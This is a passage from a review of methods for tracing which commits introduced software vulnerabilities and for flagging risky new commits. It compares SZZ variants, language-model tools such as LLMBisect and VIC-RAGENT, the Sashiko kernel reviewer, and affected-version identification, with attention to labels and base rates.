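Qi and colleagues also ran other tools on their 783 hand-labelled fixes from the NVD, tcpdump and Vim, and on their Linux set, whose labels come from `Fixes:` tags. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

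| Method | NVD | tcpdump | Vim | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SZZ | 41 | 52 | 76 | 44 |
| Vercation | 39 | 44 | 66 | 27 |
| LLMBisect | 37 | 49 | 31 | 66 |
| V-SZZ | 35 | 40 | 67 | 41 |
| LLM4SZZ | 34 | 23 | 54 | 51 |

D-SZZ scores highest on all three hand-labelled sets, but LLMBisect beats it by more than 20 points on Linux. LLMBisect scores 37% on the NVD set, far below the 91% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the kernel.

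D-SZZ's narrow lead on the NVD set depends on how one weighs false answers. Its recall there was 73% and its precision 29%, so it returned about 2.5 commits per fix. LLMBisect returned one commit per fix and was right 37% of the time. D-SZZ found the right commit about twice as often, but someone would have to pick it out from the others.

Qi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the quality of the commit messages. Kernel developers often describe in detail how a flaw arose, which gives a language model clues that ordinary projects do not provide. They cite a hand-labelled case in which LLMBisect failed, where the fix's entire message was "Fixed #2581", the number of a bug report. They add that long code changes can exceed what a model can take in at once. In one Vim case, LLM4SZZ identified the right statement and began to trace it, but at an older commit the statement fell outside the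 extract the model received.

### How much of the difference messages explain

The test without messages partly supports this explanation. Removing every message lowered LLMBisect's accuracy on the kernel by 20 points, so poor messages should lower it elsewhere too. But it still scored 71% without any messages, nearly twice its score on the NVD set, where many fixes presumably had useful messages. Within the re-test, its scores on Linux and the NVD set also differed by about 29 points, more than the drop from removing messages. Unless the newer model relies on messages more than the old one did, something else must also have lowered the NVD score.

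One likely cause is the change of model. LLMBisect originally used OpenAI's o1, which was no longer available, so Qi and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5-mini, which they describe as the closest alternative, with stronger reasoning. Yet LLMBisect scored 66% on their Linux set, 25 points below its original result, although the commit messages were as detailed as those in the original set. The two sets contain different flaws, which may explain part of the drop, but LLMBisect had also done much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced o1 with GPT-4o.

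The labels also changed. The hand labels mark the earliest commit with the flaw, whereas LLMBisect looks for the last commit that contributed to it. V-SZZ and D-SZZ both look for the oldest commit and never use commit messages, yet their results also changed between the hand-labelled sets and Linux. V-SZZ's lead over SZZ disappeared on Linux. D-SZZ's lead over SEM-SZZ, which also uses no language model and returns the candidate closest to the fix, shrank from between 7 and 19 points to almost nothing. Commit messages cannot have caused either shift, so the different projects or the different labels must have, and both would have affected LLMBisect too.

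The scores of the other two language-model tools fit the explanation poorly. Vercation did worst of all on Linux, with 27%, although Qi and colleagues write that methods based on language models did better there. This may be because Vercation relies on the CVE description instead of the commit message. It also returned fewer than one answer for every two introducing commits. Qi and colleagues point out that LLM4SZZ fell back on its weaker strategy in 40% of cases, but it did so about as often in its original tests, so the fallback cannot explain a lower score here.

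The two papers also contradict each other about what the Linux messages contained. Qi and colleagues say that the messages in their Linux set include the identifier of the introducing commit, and that they followed LLMBisect in including it. Zhang and colleagues say that they removed the `Fixes:` tags before their experiments. LLMBisect adds any commit identified in the fix's message to its candidates, so it should have scored much higher than 66% in the re-test if the identifiers had still been there. The tags therefore probably did not reach the model. Even with the tags removed, developers sometimes also identify the introducing commit in the text of the message, where LLMBisect would find it. Risse and Böhme hid both the tags and those identifiers in their tests.

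The tests of agents, which the re-test did not include, give better evidence that messages matter. Simple-SZZ-Agent did worse on the Apache projects than on Linux or the two GitHub sets. The Linux labels come from tags, and the GitHub sets consist of fixes whose developers had mentioned the introducing commit in the message. In both cases, somebody had worked out where the bug came from before writing the message, so they may have described it more fully. Researchers labelled the Apache bugs by hand, without selecting for such fixes. The lower Apache score is partly due to bugs introduced in files the fix did not change, which the agent cannot find. But even when the fix and the introducing commit had changed a common file, the score was 0.75 on Apache and between 0.82 and 0.86 on the other sets.

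So messages probably matter, and test sets built from tags probably overstate the accuracy of the tools that use them, but nobody has measured by how much. The NVD set includes some kernel fixes with hand labels. Scoring LLMBisect's results on those fixes once against the hand labels and once against the tags would be one way to separate the effect of the messages from that of the labels.

### Causes that the fix does not lead to

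Even with better commit messages and better models, most of these tools would still fail to trace some flaws, because neither the message nor the diff leads to the cause. For both LLMBisect and Simple-SZZ-Agent, the most common case is a flaw that arose in a file the fix does not change. SZZ, its variants and LLM4SZZ can in principle return commits from other files, but none scored above 0.10 on such bugs in Risse and Böhme's older test sets.

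Program analysis does not solve this problem. VicDiff and D-SZZ stay within the changed functions, and TraceVIC follows the history of lines in the changed files. CVE-2023-3212, another kernel flaw, shows the problem even within one project's code. One of the statements essential to the flaw is in a function that the fix does not touch, so VicDiff left it out. The remaining statements also matched older versions without the flaw, so VicDiff marked those versions as vulnerable. When several functions share a variable, D-SZZ falls back on tracing the last earlier statement that mentions it, or the function's declaration, but the line it traces may be unrelated to the flaw.

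Searching more widely can produce more false answers, as happened when Tanish and colleagues gave TraceVIC more of the surrounding code. Agents that can search the whole repository are the most promising approach so far, but AgentSZZ still found fewer than half of the Linux commits of this kind.

Tanish and colleagues excluded 89 vulnerabilities in files of more than 5,000 lines because the introducing commit was the one that first added all the code in the file. A tool may be right to return such a commit, but the commit shows little about how the flaw arose, since the developers may have written the code in many steps before adding it to the repository.

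### Flaws with several causes and commits with several purposes

Some flaws arise only when two changes, each harmless alone, combine, as in the kernel flaw with the cleared pointer. A good tool could find both diffs in the history, but which one "introduced" the flaw depends on how that word is defined, so further analysis of the code won't settle it.

Most tests nevertheless have only one correct answer for each vulnerability. Risse and Böhme allow several but warn that even a fixed set of introducing commits may oversimplify how a bug came about. Tanish and colleagues list interacting commits among the problems they leave for future work.

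The opposite problem occurs when a commit combines a repair with other changes, because the diff does not mark which lines belong to the repair. Tanish and colleagues examined 21 of TraceVIC's failures on the kernel. In seven, the fix deleted many lines, and in another six it included a large reorganisation of the code. The network then tended to rank the unrelated changes above the faulty line. In two more cases, the fix only moved code, and the network focused on a large block that had moved with the faulty line instead of on the line itself.

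The filters in VicDiff and D-SZZ mainly handle such fixes, and D-SZZ's drop from 41% to 16% without its patterns shows how much noise an unfiltered fix contains. But filters can only remove the kinds of changes their designers expected. Guo and He left complicated reorganisations in place because they could not recognise them reliably. A commit message can help if it describes the repair separately from the other changes, but it can also mislead a model.

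### How reliable the labels are

Every score in these tests measures agreement with labels, some of which are wrong. Zhang and colleagues corrected the tags in 11 of their 200 cases (5.5%), so a perfect tool would have scored only 94.5% against the uncorrected tags. This error rate hardly affects the comparison between LLMBisect at 91% and V-SZZ at 51%, but it is larger than many of the differences between the newer tools.

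Wrong labels matter more as the tools improve. In the best run of Simple-SZZ-Agent, three of the 13 failures had doubtful labels. If the agent was right in all three, it answered 90 of 100 correctly instead of 87, and nearly a quarter of its apparent errors were labeling errors.

Labelling by hand avoids mistakes in the tags but introduces the annotators' own judgment. For the NVD, tcpdump and Vim sets, three of the paper's authors labelled every case independently, then discussed their disagreements. This guards against individual slips, but not against the bias of a rule that all three shared, such as taking the earliest commit with the flaw.

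Some labels may be impossible to derive from the material the tools receive. A kernel developer who writes a `Fixes:` tag may have seen a bug report, watched the program fail or known the code for years. Risse and Böhme accept that this may make some of their cases undecidable from the fix and the history alone. They argue that this does not invalidate their results, because the practical task is to find the commit a developer would name. That is true for someone filling in missing tags, but less so for a distributor who has to know whether an old release contains a flaw, because a tool that reproduces a wrong tag gives the distributor a wrong answer.

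Running the program can settle some of these cases because it can show whether an attacker could trigger a flaw at a given point in the history, which a diff does not. But this requires an input that triggers the flaw, and most kernel CVEs lack one.

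## Judging new commits before any fix exists, 2015 to 2026

Commit-time detection is harder than backward tracing because there is no fix yet to help locate the flaw. The new commit may not show the flaw directly either. In the photo viewer's March 2019 commit, for example, the mistake is a missing check.

Harmful commits are also rare. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) collected 993,704 commits from the Linux kernel and 88,178 from FFmpeg, and labelled those known to have introduced a vulnerability. They found 4,614 in Linux, about one in 215, and 5,101 in FFmpeg, about one in 17. The labelling methods probably explain part of the difference. The Linux labels come from `Fixes:` tags. FFmpeg's developers have no such convention, so its labels come from V-SZZ, which can return several commits for one fix. All the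 other commits count as harmless, although some must contain flaws nobody has found yet.

### VCCFinder and the circumstances of a commit

Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) built VCCFinder, the best-known early system, to help reviewers decide which commits to read first. They gathered 170,860 commits from 66 C and C++ projects and traced 718 CVEs to 640 introducing commits. For each fix, they ran git blame on the deleted lines and on the lines next to each addition, then chose the commit blamed most often. They checked 96 of the results by hand and found three wrong.

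VCCFinder considers who made a change and under what circumstances, as well as the code itself. Its clues include the words in the diff and the message, the size of the change, how often the same files had changed before, and the author's share of the project's commits. It converts each clue into a token that is either present or absent, after sorting numbers into ranges. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, learns a weight for each token and adds up the weights of those present:

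score(x) = Σₛ wₛ · b(x, s)

Here b(x, s) is 1 if commit x has token s and 0 otherwise, and wₛ is the token's weight. A higher score means a more suspicious commit, and a reviewer can see which tokens contributed most to the score.

Some of the clues differ clearly between the two groups. Introducing commits added 306 lines on average, compared with 72 for the others. Authors with less than 1% of a project's commits introduced a known vulnerability in 0.49% of their commits, about five times the rate for frequent contributors. Still, more than 99% of these infrequent contributors' commits had no known flaw. VCCFinder flagged the commit that introduced CVE-2012-2119, a buffer overflow in a Linux network driver. It did so because the file changed often, the author had contributed little to the kernel and the code used network sockets, so a reviewer would still have had to find the overflow.

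Perl and colleagues trained VCCFinder on commits up to the end of 2010 and tested it on those from 2011 to 2014, of which 219 had introduced a known flaw and about 79,200 had not. At one setting it flagged 89 commits, 53 of them correctly, for a recall of 24% and a precision of 60%. Flawfinder, a tool that looks for risky function calls, also caught 53 but raised 5,460 false alarms, compared with VCCFinder's 36. Catching more flaws with VCCFinder meant reading many more harmless commits, as the 1,000 it ranked most suspicious included 105 of the 219.

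### Fixes as the only harmless examples

A precision of 60% is remarkable when fewer than three commits in 1,000 are harmful, and nobody seems to have matched it since. Riom, Sawadogo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the VCCFinder approach for the identification of vulnerability-contributing commits*, tried to repeat the result. They could not get the original data or a complete program, so they rebuilt the classifier and used a different database that Perl and colleagues gave them. They ran three tests, each time adjusting the classifier to catch 61 of 253 introducing commits, the same 24% recall:

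| Trained on | Tested on | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing commits and fixes | Introducing commits and fixes | 5 | 92% |
| Introducing commits and fixes | All commits | 3,145 | 2% |
| All commits | All commits | 695 | 8% |

Riom and colleagues could not tell whether the gap between 8% and 60% came from the different data or from details missing from the original paper. The first two rows show the same classifier, so its precision fell from 92% to 2% only because the second test included ordinary commits.

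Researchers often use fixes as their harmless examples because they already have them and can usually assume that a fix does not create another flaw. But a test with only fixes and vulnerability-introducing commits measures how well a method can tell commits that create vulnerabilities from commits that repair them, and most commits in practice do neither.

Several later classifiers were tested in this easier way. CodeJIT (2024), for example, represents the changed code as a graph and analyzes it with a neural network. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it caught 80% of introducing commits with a precision of 90%. They compared it with seven other classifiers in two settings, one with only introducing commits and fixes and one with all commits. Their main measure, PR-AUC, averages precision over all levels of recall, from strict thresholds that flag few commits to loose ones that flag many.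 A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of introducing commits in the test set.

| Classifier | What it uses | FFmpeg, fixes only | FFmpeg, all commits | Linux, fixes only | Linux, all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPredict | Number of lines added | 0.558 | 0.041 | 0.610 | 0.010 |
| VCCFinder, as rebuilt by Riom and colleagues | Code statistics, history, message | 0.895 | 0.071 | 0.809 | 0.013 |
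| CodeJIT | Graph of the changed code | 0.798 | 0.079 | not tested | not tested |
| SimCom | Change statistics, message, diff | 0.921 | 0.134 | 0.892 | 0.031 |
| JITFine | The same, with a pretrained code model | 0.959 | 0.111 | 0.885 | 0.005 |
| Average of all those tested | | 0.833 | 0.091 | 0.805 | 0.016 |
| Guessing (approximate) | | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Part of this drop comes from the rarity of introducing commits, which lowers the score for guessing too. But the classifiers also became worse at telling commits apart. Nguyen and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random introducing commit above a random harmless one. This measure does not depend on how rare introducing commits are, and guessing gives 0.5. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on FFmpeg and from 0.85 to 0.64 on Linux, so introducing commits are harder to distinguish from ordinary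 commits than from fixes.

JITFine was the best classifier on FFmpeg when the only harmless commits were fixes, but it did no better than guessing on the full Linux set. It had so few harmful examples to train on that it learned to label almost everything harmless, and it did worse than LAPredict, which only counts added lines. Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless commits raised the average score on Linux from 0.016 to 0.062, with DeepJIT reaching 0.160. Other standard remedies, such as adding artificial examples of harmful commits, made little difference or lowered the scores.

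### CLNX and rewriting code as text

Language models were first used for this task as trained classifiers. CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, learned from code in six programming languages, but not C or C++. Training it further on C++ is expensive and had helped little. Qin, Wu and Han (2025), in *CLNX*, instead rewrote C and C++ functions to look more like ordinary text:

1. CLNX divides a function into blocks of statements that run one after another without branching.
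2. It marks the blocks within three lines of any code that the commit removes, then picks one path through the function that passes through as many of them as possible. If several paths are equally good, it takes the shortest. It drops the rest of the function.
3. It replaces symbols with words. For example, `a->b` becomes "access b via pointer a".

CodeBERT then trains on the rewritten functions. On code from FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, its precision rose from 67% to 75%, its recall from 45% to 52% and its F1 from 54% to 61%. About 42% of the 25,872 functions in the dataset counted as vulnerable. A program that flagged every function would therefore have a precision of 42% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 59%, so the gain in precision is more informative than the F1.

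Qin and colleagues also report that CodeBERT did much better than GPT-4, but their figures for GPT-4 contain a mistake. They give a precision of 37%, a recall of 33% and an F1 of 42%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than both.

The labels raise a more serious doubt. The functions come from Devign, a public collection that Nguyen and colleagues use as a source of fix commits. If the commits in CLNX's test were also fixes, the lines they removed often marked the location of the flaw, and CLNX chose its path around those lines. Removed lines don't show where a new commit introduces a flaw. In the photo viewer, for example, the March 2019 commit only adds the faulty copying line, which the May 2024 fix removes.

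Qin and colleagues also ran the trained model on 35 open-source projects. It flagged 106 commits, and they verified that 38 of these introduced vulnerabilities. This is a precision of 36%, about half its precision in the test.

### VIC-RAGENT's stages

VIC-RAGENT, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, needs no training of its own. It prompts a general language model in several roles:

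1. **Preparation.** One agent summarises how the changed code fits into the file, including which functions call each other and how data moves between them. Another reads the commit message, works out what the developer wanted to do, and checks whether the code matches.
2. **First inspection.** A third agent uses both summaries to list suspicious pieces of code in six categories, such as memory safety, input validation and access control. It includes doubtful cases, so that few real flaws are lost at this point.
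3. **Reanalysis.** The same agent examines each piece again with its category in mind. If a store of past cases contains a very similar commit, the agent also receives the report on that commit.
4. **Final decision.** The agent checks each remaining piece once more, with the model set to give less random answers. If it confirms at least one, VIC-RAGENT flags the commit.

After flagging a commit, the system writes a report and adds it to the store.

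Chen and colleagues tested VIC-RAGENT on 241 commits from V-SZZ's dataset. They had started with 360, but left out commits that were too long for the model, could not be retrieved or made the system fail. Of the 241, 106 had introduced a vulnerability and the other 135 were all fixes, so this test also contains no ordinary commits. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per commit |
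|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67% | 9% | 16% | $0.008 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 86% | 6% | 11% | $0.008 |
| CodeAgent, an earlier system for code review | 64% | 22% | 33% | $0.022 |
| VIC-RAGENT | 70% | 48% | 57% | $0.049 |
| VIC-RAGENT without the final decision | 67% | 57% | 62% | not given |
| Flagging every commit, for comparison | 44% | 100% | 61% | none |

When asked directly, the model flagged only about 15 of the 241 commits. LLMBisect's model, by contrast, accepted too many of the earlier commits it checked. The two tests differed in both the model and the question. A tracing tool's prompt states that a flaw exists, and the model judges whether this commit caused it. At commit time, the model must first judge whether there is a flaw at all. VIC-RAGENT's first inspection makes the model list possible flaws before judging them, which probably explains much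 of its higher recall.

The final decision stage removed eight false alarms but also nine correct warnings, so F1 was higher without it. Chen and colleagues keep the stage because false alarms take up reviewers' time. F1 is a poor measure here because flagging every commit would score 61%, more than VIC-RAGENT scored with DeepSeek-V3.2 or with GPT-4o-mini (60%). VIC-RAGENT scored 66% with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

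Removing the summary of the code's structure reduced recall the most, from 48% to 35%. Removing the agent that reads the commit message reduced recall only to 45% and added two false alarms. Messages therefore helped much less than in backward tracing, where the fix's message often describes the flaw. Chen and colleagues used the developers' original messages, so they did not test how the system would respond to a message written to make a harmful change look safe.

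During the test, Chen and colleagues regularly removed reports on commits that VIC-RAGENT had wrongly flagged from its store of past cases, using the test's true labels to identify them. A project reviewing new commits has no such labels, so wrong reports could stay in the store for years and influence later decisions. This advantage probably had little effect on the test results, since removing the whole reanalysis stage, including the store, lowered F1 only from 57% to 54%.

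DeepSeek-V3.2 may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 20 commits linked to CVEs published between March 2025 and March 2026. VIC-RAGENT found six of the 11 introducing commits and wrongly flagged three of the nine fixes. Asking the model directly found four and wrongly flagged one. VIC-RAGENT did about as well as it had on the older cases, but a difference of two commits is too small to show that it works better than asking directly on new cases.

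### What the false alarms would mean in practice

In the main test, VIC-RAGENT flagged 51 of the 106 commits that introduced vulnerabilities (48.1% recall) and 22 of the 135 fixes (a 16.3% false-alarm rate). Its precision was 70%, but 44% of the commits in the test had introduced vulnerabilities, and precision would be lower if that share were smaller.

Suppose instead that one commit in 100 introduces a vulnerability, an assumed rate between those measured for Linux and FFmpeg. Among 10,000 new commits, 100 would be harmful. VIC-RAGENT would flag about 48 of them and miss the other 52. It would also flag about 1,613 of the 9,900 harmless commits, so only about 3% of its 1,661 alarms would be correct.

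In general, if p is the share of commits that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

With VIC-RAGENT's r and f, this gives:

| Share of harmful commits | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|
| 44%, as in the test | 70% |
| 5.8%, as labelled in FFmpeg | 15% |
| 1%, the assumption above | 2.9% |
| 0.46%, as labelled in Linux | 1.4% |

Running the model would cost less than having developers check its false alarms. At $0.049 per commit, running it on 10,000 commits would cost about $490, or roughly $10 for each flaw found. If a developer needed ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the 1,613 false alarms would take about 270 hours.

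If one commit in 100 is harmful, half the alarms would be right only if the system flagged about one harmless commit in 200 (0.5%), instead of one in six. A test with 135 harmless commits is too small to measure such a low rate, because a system that good would be expected to raise fewer than one false alarm on it.

The calculation also assumes that VIC-RAGENT would flag ordinary commits as often as it flags fixes. It might flag them less often, because many ordinary commits change code that has little to do with security. When Riom and colleagues trained the rebuilt VCCFinder on introducing commits and fixes, however, it wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of all harmless commits but only about 0.6% of the fixes. That classifier had learned what fixes look like, whereas VIC-RAGENT uses a general model, so VIC-RAGENT may not show the same difference.

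### The same flaw in its original form

Even a good detector of known vulnerabilities may fail on new commits, because most detectors learn from code as it was just before the fix. By then, other developers may have edited the vulnerable function many times, as they had in the photo viewer.

Qi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained six detectors, which judge whole functions rather than commits, on 6,497 functions taken from just before a fix and 89,240 harmless ones. They then tested them on newer vulnerabilities, using 1,186 functions in their last form before the fix and 266 in the form in which the flaw first appeared. They left out original versions that were identical to the last one. The table gives the share of vulnerable functions that each detector caught:

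| Detector | Last form before the fix | Original form |
|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 63.7% | 3.0% |
| ReVeal | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| CodeBERT | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| PDBERT | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Devign | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| VulBERTa | 5.9% | 5.6% |

LineVul, an older classifier based on the same type of neural network as language models, had by far the best result on the last form of the functions and the worst on the original form, where it caught only eight of 266. Someone who chose a detector by its score on the usual kind of test would have picked the one least suited to new commits.

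The other detectors dropped less or not at all. ReVeal lost about seven points, and CodeBERT and PDBERT did slightly better on the original forms, though both missed most flaws in either form. Qi and colleagues think CodeBERT and PDBERT generalize better because they were pretrained on large amounts of code, and they treat LineVul as a model trained from scratch. But Chen and colleagues list LineVul among the detectors that use pretrained language models. If they are right, pretraining alone cannot explain the difference. LineVul may have learned details that are common in code just before a fix but have little to do with the flaw.

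Qi and colleagues then used D-SZZ, their tracing tool, to find earlier versions of the vulnerable functions and added these to the training data. LineVul then detected 24% of the flaws in their original form and 66% in their last form, but its precision fell from 93% to 32% and its F1 from 67% to 41%. With the same additions, ReVeal detected 40% of the original forms, the most of any detector, but its precision fell from 66% to 31%. Some of the added examples may have been wrong, because D-SZZ often returns commits that did not introduce the flaw. In a project where few commits are harmful, such a loss of precision could make a detector unusable.

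### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Developers already use language models to review new changes. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, describe Sashiko, an agent system that Google's AI and infrastructure team built and that reviews changes to the Linux kernel. It looks for bugs of every kind, not only vulnerabilities. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the public service reviews everything submitted to the kernel's main mailing list, where developers post changes before maintainers accept them. Google pays for the computing. The program is open source, but the public service runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed Google model. Gushchin (2026) explains in *Re: Stop false review statements* that, to his knowledge, open models were not as good.

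According to the Sashiko project's documentation, the system found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on the last 1,000 kernel commits with `Fixes:` tags. The developers did not filter these commits, so the test was not limited to easy cases. They also say that Sashiko is in some sense already better than people, because human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, who would score zero on this test however many bugs they caught, because a bug caught in review never enters the kernel and so never needs a `Fixes:` tag. The test does show that Sashiko can catch many bugs that reviewers miss.

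The false-alarm rate is less certain. The documentation puts it within 20%, based on a limited manual check. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, a kernel developer replying to the launch announcement in March 2026 guessed that about half the results were noise, but still called them very useful because they had led to several fixes. The two estimates may count different things, since a correct remark can still be noise to a developer who wanted comments only on the new change. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) classified the system's findings and found that about 9% explicitly discussed problems that had existed before the change. Repetition added little noise. In 16 areas of the kernel, only one pair of findings was nearly the same, and both concerned similar changes by one author.

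Even if half of Sashiko's findings are noise, the share that are correct is far higher than the 3% in the VIC-RAGENT example, but this doesn't mean Sashiko is that much better at finding vulnerabilities. It also reports ordinary bugs, which are much more common. Kernel developers tag more than 11,000 fixes a year, while Nguyen and colleagues found only 4,614 commits in the kernel's whole collected history that had introduced a known vulnerability. Sashiko also checks changes before human reviewers have removed the obvious mistakes, so there are more bugs to find. If it reported only vulnerabilities, the same number of false warnings would make up a much larger share of its output.

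Some developers object to recording the tool's work in the project's history. In the May 2026 discussion that Gushchin joined, the kernel developer Krzysztof Kozlowski argued that a note about a tool's analysis would mean nothing to him when he looked at the commit again a year later.

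## Affected versions, database errors and other uses of traced commits, 2022 to 2026

A vulnerability affects a release if the release contains the commit that introduced it but not the commit that fixed it. Git can list every release that contains a given commit, so a program that has both commits can find the affected releases automatically.

### From two commits to a list of releases

In the photo viewer, releases 2 (2020) and 3 (2022) came out between the March 2019 commit and the fix, so they are affected. Release 1 came out two months before the flaw. The table shows the list of affected releases a tool would produce from each commit it might return, assuming a developer created the file in 2018.

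| Commit the tool returns | Releases it marks | Error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, created the file | 1, 2 and 3 | Marks release 1 falsely | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| March 2019, added the flaw | 2 and 3 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June 2019, renamed a variable | 2 and 3 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| August 2021, changed the indentation | 3 | Misses release 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| January 2023, added an option | None | Misses releases 2 and 3 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

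A missed version leaves people exposed. Someone running release 2 would see the list from the fourth row, conclude that the flaw does not affect them, and keep using a program that an attacker can crash with a photo. A falsely marked version wastes effort, because someone running release 1 would upgrade or investigate needlessly. Missed versions are usually the more serious error, but falsely marked ones add up for a company that must check hundreds of warnings.

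The June 2019 commit did not introduce the flaw, but it still gives the correct list of affected versions because no release came out between it and the commit that did. Wrong commits that still give the right versions are the main reason tools score higher at identifying affected versions than at identifying the commits that introduced vulnerabilities.

### Why version scores are higher

Qi and colleagues scored several tools both ways on their hand-labelled flaws from tcpdump and Vim. These are the F1 scores in percent:

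| Method | tcpdump, commits | tcpdump, versions | Vim, commits | Vim, versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SZZ | 52 | 94 | 76 | 95 |
| Vercation | 44 | 89 | 66 | 86 |
| V-SZZ | 40 | 84 | 67 | 91 |
| SZZ | 29 | 82 | 48 | 89 |
| LLM4SZZ | 23 | 74 | 54 | 85 |

D-SZZ traces the statement that uses the value a fix protects. In one Vim case, it stopped at a commit that had only reorganised the code. The commit that introduced the vulnerability was two days older. Both commits went into the same version, so the list of affected versions was still correct.

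The scoring method also helps. When a tool returns several commits for one fix, Qi and colleagues mark every release that contains any of them, so a wrong commit can add unaffected releases only if it is older than the right one. This probably explains much of the rise in D-SZZ's precision on tcpdump, from 40% for commits to 94% for versions. Each release also counts separately, so missing one of forty affected releases lowers a tool's score only slightly.

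LLM4SZZ has the opposite weakness. It tends to return commits close to the fix. On tcpdump, 99% of the versions it marked as affected were correct, but it found only 59% of all affected versions.

An error of one step in tracing a vulnerability's origin can cause vulnerable versions to be missed. *VICBench* (2026), a set of 100 vulnerabilities in several programming languages, includes CVE-2021-44878, which a 2016 commit introduced. A tool that stopped at a 2018 reorganisation of the code would miss two years of vulnerable versions.

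Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from the kernel's numbering. Suppose a flaw entered in version 5.0 and developers fixed it in 6.0. A tool that dates it to 5.1 and a tool that dates it to 5.19 both return the wrong commit, but the first misses one release and the second misses 19. They therefore also counted releases for LLMBisect, their tool that has a language model compare candidate commits. The table covers the same 200 kernel flaws as before and counts each pair of a flaw and a release:

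| Method | Falsely marked | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBisect | 151 | 146 | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| V-SZZ | 1,660 | 85 | 71.4% | 98.0% | 82.6% |
| V0Finder | 56 | 2,748 | 96.6% | 36.7% | 53.2% |

V-SZZ missed fewer affected releases than LLMBisect but gave eleven times as many false warnings. It looks for the oldest commit, so when it is wrong, it usually starts the range of affected releases too early, which is safer than starting it too late. V0Finder treats almost any edit to a function as the start of the flaw, and it missed nearly two thirds of the affected releases.

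The three rows cover the same flaws but imply slightly different totals of affected pairs, from 4,225 to 4,342. There must be a mistake somewhere, but it is far too small to change the order.

### A harder test on nine projects

Zhang and colleagues counted only major kernel releases, such as 5.0 and 5.1. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, the 2025 comparison of 12 tools on 1,128 vulnerabilities, set a harder test. It includes minor releases and covers nine C and C++ projects, with 717 of the vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, two annotators separately looked for the vulnerable statements, traced the history of those statements and marked every release between the introducing commit and the fix. A third annotator helped settle the 134 cases on which they disagreed. The resulting lists contain about 59,000 affected releases, or roughly 52 per vulnerability.

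Six of the tools trace lines and six match code. Only LLM4SZZ uses a language model, here the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The strictest measure is the share of flaws for which a tool lists exactly the right affected releases. Another measure allows extra releases but no missing ones, since missing releases are more dangerous. The last two rows show combinations of tools.

| Method | Exact list | No release missed | F1 for versions |
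|---|---|---|---|
| VCCFinder's tracing rule | 44.9% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| The lifetime method of Alexopoulos and colleagues | 44.8% | 68.5% | 77.8% |
| V-SZZ | 41.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| SEM-SZZ | 41.0% | 55.1% | 73.2% |
| LLM4SZZ | 40.7% | 58.9% | 72.3% |
| ReDeBug, the best matching tool | 37.0% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LLM4SZZ+ | 50.7% | not given | 81.8% |
| Majority vote of five tools | 55.0% | not given | 84.8% |

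The best single tool was the simple rule from 2015 that selects the commit that git blame returns most often. It still missed at least one affected release for 31% of the flaws.

Release branches cause many of the errors. Five of the nine projects, which account for 84% of the flaws, maintain several versions in parallel. When their developers fix a flaw in the current code, they copy the fix to older branches, often with changes. Suppose the photo viewer's developers had also published release 3.1 in June 2024, with a copy of the fix. Release 3.1 would contain the March 2019 commit but not the original fix commit, so the simple rule would mark it as vulnerable although it is safe. A tool can also miss vulnerable releases if developers copied the faulty change to an older branch. Of the six tracing tools, only V-SZZ looks for copies of a fix on other branches, and it missed relevant ones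 in 13 of 100 sampled cases.

LLM4SZZ+ combines parts of several tools. A language model chooses the lines to trace, git blame traces them back one step, a fixed rule picks the commit, and V-SZZ's method looks for copies of the fix. Letting the model pick the commit as well lowered the share of exactly correct lists of affected versions by 7.3 points. LLMBisect's model does this step very well, which may be because it compares candidates with each other while LLM4SZZ's model judges them one at a time, or because the models themselves differ.

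The 55% for the majority vote is probably a little high, because the researchers tried all 502 possible groups of three, five, seven or nine tools from a pool of ten and reported the one that did best on the same flaws.

V-SZZ was run in all these tests, so its scores give a rough idea of how hard each one is. Its F1 for versions was 91% on Vim, 84% on tcpdump, 83% on the kernel's major releases and 77% on this benchmark. LLMBisect's 96.5% would therefore probably be lower on this benchmark. The 2026 agents were tested on commits from other collections, so their results do not show whether an agent would get more than 55% of these lists exactly right.

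### Errors in the NVD

Most users rely on a database such as the NVD and never run a tracing tool. *VICBench* cites the V-SZZ paper's finding that the NVD had false version information for 99 of 172 CVEs.

Cheng and colleagues describe two common kinds of record. Some list every version up to the one named in the flaw report and can wrongly include safe versions. Others list only that version and can omit vulnerable ones. The record for CVE-2018-5785, a flaw in the image library OpenJPEG, listed only version 2.3.0, but a manual check showed that all versions from 2.1.1 to 2.3.0 were vulnerable. In the journal version of their paper, they report that Vercation found 202 wrong versions in NVD records.

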